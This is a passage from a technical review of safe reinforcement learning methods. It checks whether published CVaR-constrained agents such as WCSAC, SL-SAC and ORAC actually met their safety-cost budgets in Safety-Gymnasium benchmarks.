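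They also write that the Gaussian version trained at α = 0.5 still produces "some unsafe trajectories" but with a much lower likelihood. But on PointGoal this agent had a mean cost of 37.2 and a CVaR of 38.3, so the lower-cost half of its episodes still averaged 36.2. At least 92 percent of its episodes must have exceeded the budget of 25, whereas the table implies that at most 88 percent did for the Gaussian version trained at α = 1. The table doesn't match the description, and finding out why would require the individual episode costs.

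### WCSAC in other researchers' tests

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also tests the quantile version of WCSAC at α = 0.5, with five runs, 400-step episodes and a budget of 10. CVaR was 14.3 ± 4.2 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 ± 5.7 on PointButton1, or 1.4 and 2.6 times the budget. On PointGoal1, the cheaper half of episodes by safety cost averaged 1.7 and the other half 14.3, so the narrow spread did not reappear.

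The paper suggests that the agent fails because its CVaR estimate is hard to optimise, so it tests a modified WCSAC based on the formula that gives CVaR as a minimum over thresholds t. For a fixed t, the agent only has to learn an ordinary average, which is easier, and a separate procedure searches for a good t. With this change, CVaR fell to 9.0 ± 1.6 on PointGoal1 and 13.0 ± 4.4 on PointButton1. The paper uses the modified version in all its main comparisons except the maze, so those WCSAC results don't describe the original algorithm.

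The simulator, episode length and budget all differed from the 2022 study, so this was not an exact replication. In a third test, Keswani and colleagues ran WCSAC with a quantile critic on PointGoal1 with the usual budget of 25. Its mean cost was 3.2, compared with 20.8 in the 2022 study, and its return was 5.5. The three results differ so much that a published pass for WCSAC is weak evidence about another implementation, even on a similar task.

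### Trained on CVaR but tested on mean cost

Keswani and colleagues trained their agent, SL-SAC, to keep CVaR at α = 0.5 within a budget of 25. SL-SAC's penalty weight depends on the CVaR of recent training episodes, so an error in the critic's estimate can't directly stop the weight from rising. They trained five runs on each of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and tested the agents with 30 evaluation episodes. However, their results table includes only return and mean cost.

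The means still limit how high CVaR can be, since CVaR at α = 0.5 is at most twice the mean. SL-SAC's mean cost is below 12.5 on seven of the ten tasks, so its CVaR on the tested episodes must be within budget on those tasks. Hopper's mean of 12.53 is slightly too high to guarantee this. On PointGoal1 and PointCircle1, where the means are 16.9 and 19.2, CVaR could be on either side of the budget. At α = 0.1, the means are low enough to guarantee a pass on only three tasks (HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer). Averaging the worst half of the recorded costs on each task would have shown whether CVaR at α = 0.5 was within budget.

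The ± figures don't resolve the undecided tasks. Keswani and his co-authors describe them as standard errors across seeds, but five of SL-SAC's ten entries have a ± figure larger than the mean cost (2.40 ± 7.00 for Swimmer, for example), which is impossible for a standard error of nonnegative numbers. The PointGoal1 entry is 16.93 ± 2.54. If 2.54 were the standard deviation between episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 would be at most 16.93 + 3 × 2.54 = 24.6, and the agent would pass even at that stricter level. If it is a standard error over five runs, the agent could fail at α = 0.5.

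The paper also includes a theorem that if costs above VaR follow a generalised Pareto distribution with an exponential or heavier tail, a policy that meets its CVaR limit goes over budget at a rate of at most 0.37 × α, or about 18 percent at α = 0.5. Without that assumption, the rate can be much higher. For example, if 48 of 100 episodes cost 26 and the rest cost zero, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 24.96, which is within budget, but 48 percent of episodes go over budget.

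Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, compared three CVaR-trained agents at α = 0.5: WCSAC, a version of PPO with a CVaR limit, and their own agent, SIM, which learns to imitate its good episodes and avoid its bad ones. They report that the PPO version had lower costs than PPO-Lagrangian, that SIM earned more reward at the same expected cost, and that WCSAC struggled. These comparisons use expected cost and reward, so they don't show whether any agent met the CVaR limit.

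SIM's training rule also differs from a CVaR limit. An episode counts as good only if it has a high return and its cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations of the collected episodes' costs is within the budget. With the budget of 18 from the paper's main experiments and a standard deviation of 10, a good episode can cost at most 10. SIM therefore imitates only episodes that meet a stricter budget. That may well reduce the tail, but the agent can still produce bad episodes, and only a test of the finished policy would show how costly they are.

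Jiang and colleagues compared their agent, Safe SAC, with WCSAC on a simulated driving task in which a car merges into traffic. Over five runs, Safe SAC was slightly better on expected reward and expected cost. They also derived a version of their method for VaR limits but published no results for it, because no other method existed for comparison. However, testing whether a policy meets a VaR limit only requires counting the episodes over budget, not comparing it with another method.

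Other agents do not limit the CVaR of episode cost. CPPO, the agent in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, limits the risk of very low returns and has no separate safety cost. SDAC, an agent that restricts the size of each policy update, limits a combination of the mean and standard deviation of cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that this combination is not a coherent risk measure. For example, it can rate one policy as riskier than another even if the first policy's costs are never higher.

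A constraint like SDAC's can guarantee that CVaR at α = 0.1 stays within its limit if the constraint weights the standard deviation of episode cost by at least three. The Gaussian weight of 1.755 is too small to guarantee this.

### Evidence that CVaR training reduces the tail

Most of these papers mainly claim that agents trained on CVaR have smaller cost tails than agents trained on mean cost. Showing this takes less evidence than showing that an agent meets its cost budget, because the agents' CVaRs differ from each other by much more than they differ from the budget. On PointGoal1 at α = 0.5, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR is 16.5 higher than ORAC's, or about eight standard errors with ten runs each. On PointButton1 it is 19.8 higher, or almost nine standard errors. ORAC's returns were only slightly lower, at 34.2 and 13.9, compared with 35.1 and 14.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

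These results leave little doubt that ORAC has the smaller tail, but they don't show that the CVaR limit is the reason. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own limit, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 against a budget of 10. Its tail would probably have been smaller if it had met that limit. ORAC also uses five cost critics and explores differently. Relative to mean cost, ORAC's tail is no smaller than SAC-Lagrangian's. On PointGoal1, CVaR is 1.8 times the mean for ORAC and 1.6 times for SAC-Lagrangian.

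A fairer comparison would use a mean-limited agent with a lower budget, so that both agents had about the same mean cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, stricter mean limits sometimes produced an acceptable tail, at least on velocity tasks.

Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of α better in the 2022 WCSAC study by training the same algorithm at α = 1 and at α = 0.5. With the quantile critic, the agent trained at α = 1 kept its mean cost within budget on all three tasks, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 was over budget on all three. Training at α = 0.5 brought CVaR within budget each time. With the Gaussian critic, training at α = 0.5 also lowered CVaR on every task, by 22 to 46 percent, but it remained far over budget on PointGoal and CarButton. If the choice of α made no difference, the probability that CVaR would fall in all six comparisons would be 1 in 64.

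Along with these reductions, the quantile critic lowered return from 15.5 to 9.2 on PointGoal and from 1.4 to 0.6 on CarButton. An agent with no cost limit earned 21.4 on CarButton, so the agent that met the CVaR limit there was barely doing its task. The mismatch between the table and the histograms is a reason for caution about the PointGoal figures, but results on the other two tasks changed in the same direction.

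The 2021 study has the largest difference in the table, from 141.8 for SAC-Lagrangian to 14.3 for WCSAC trained at α = 0.1. Most of that difference is probably not due to the emphasis on the tail. WCSAC trained at α = 0.9, where a CVaR limit is almost the same as a limit on the mean, had a CVaR of 31.4 at α = 0.1. With only three runs of each agent, much of the gap could come from differences between runs.

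Reducing α further lowered tail cost more gradually, from 31.4 at α = 0.9 to 17.9 at α = 0.5 and 14.3 at α = 0.1. Mean cost fell from 4.2 to 1.8 and then 1.4, while return fell from 0.56 to 0.19 and then −0.43. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for about three quarters of all cost at α = 0.9 and nearly all of it at the two lower values, so training on a smaller tail fraction reduced overall cost without spreading it more evenly across episodes.

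SAC-Lagrangian's result in that study is also a kind that is scarce in Tetteh and Fleming's tests. The agent had learned to reach the goal, and its mean cost of 14.3 was within the budget of 15. But the worst 30 of its 300 episodes accounted for about 99 percent of the total cost and averaged more than nine times the budget.

### Training to a stricter limit than the test

Training an agent to a stricter standard than it has to meet can bring its cost further below the limit. In the ORAC experiments on PointButton1, the modified WCSAC had a CVaR at α = 0.5 of 11.9 ± 2.8 when trained at α = 0.5 and 8.3 ± 1.5 when trained at α = 0.25. By the earlier normal approximation, the share of runs over budget fell from 75 to 13 percent. Return also fell, from 14.2 to 10.1. On PointGoal1, the stricter training reduced return less, from 33.8 to 32.1, and lowered CVaR at α = 0.5 from 8.7 to 7.2.

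Another option is to keep α the same and lower the budget used in training. Keswani and colleagues suggest subtracting their bound on the critic's CVaR error from the budget. In their experiments, they used the full budget of 25, arguing that the critic's training loss quickly became small. But that loss compares the critic's predictions with targets partly based on its own predictions for the next step. A low loss shows that the predictions are consistent with each other, but they can still be too low for complete episodes.
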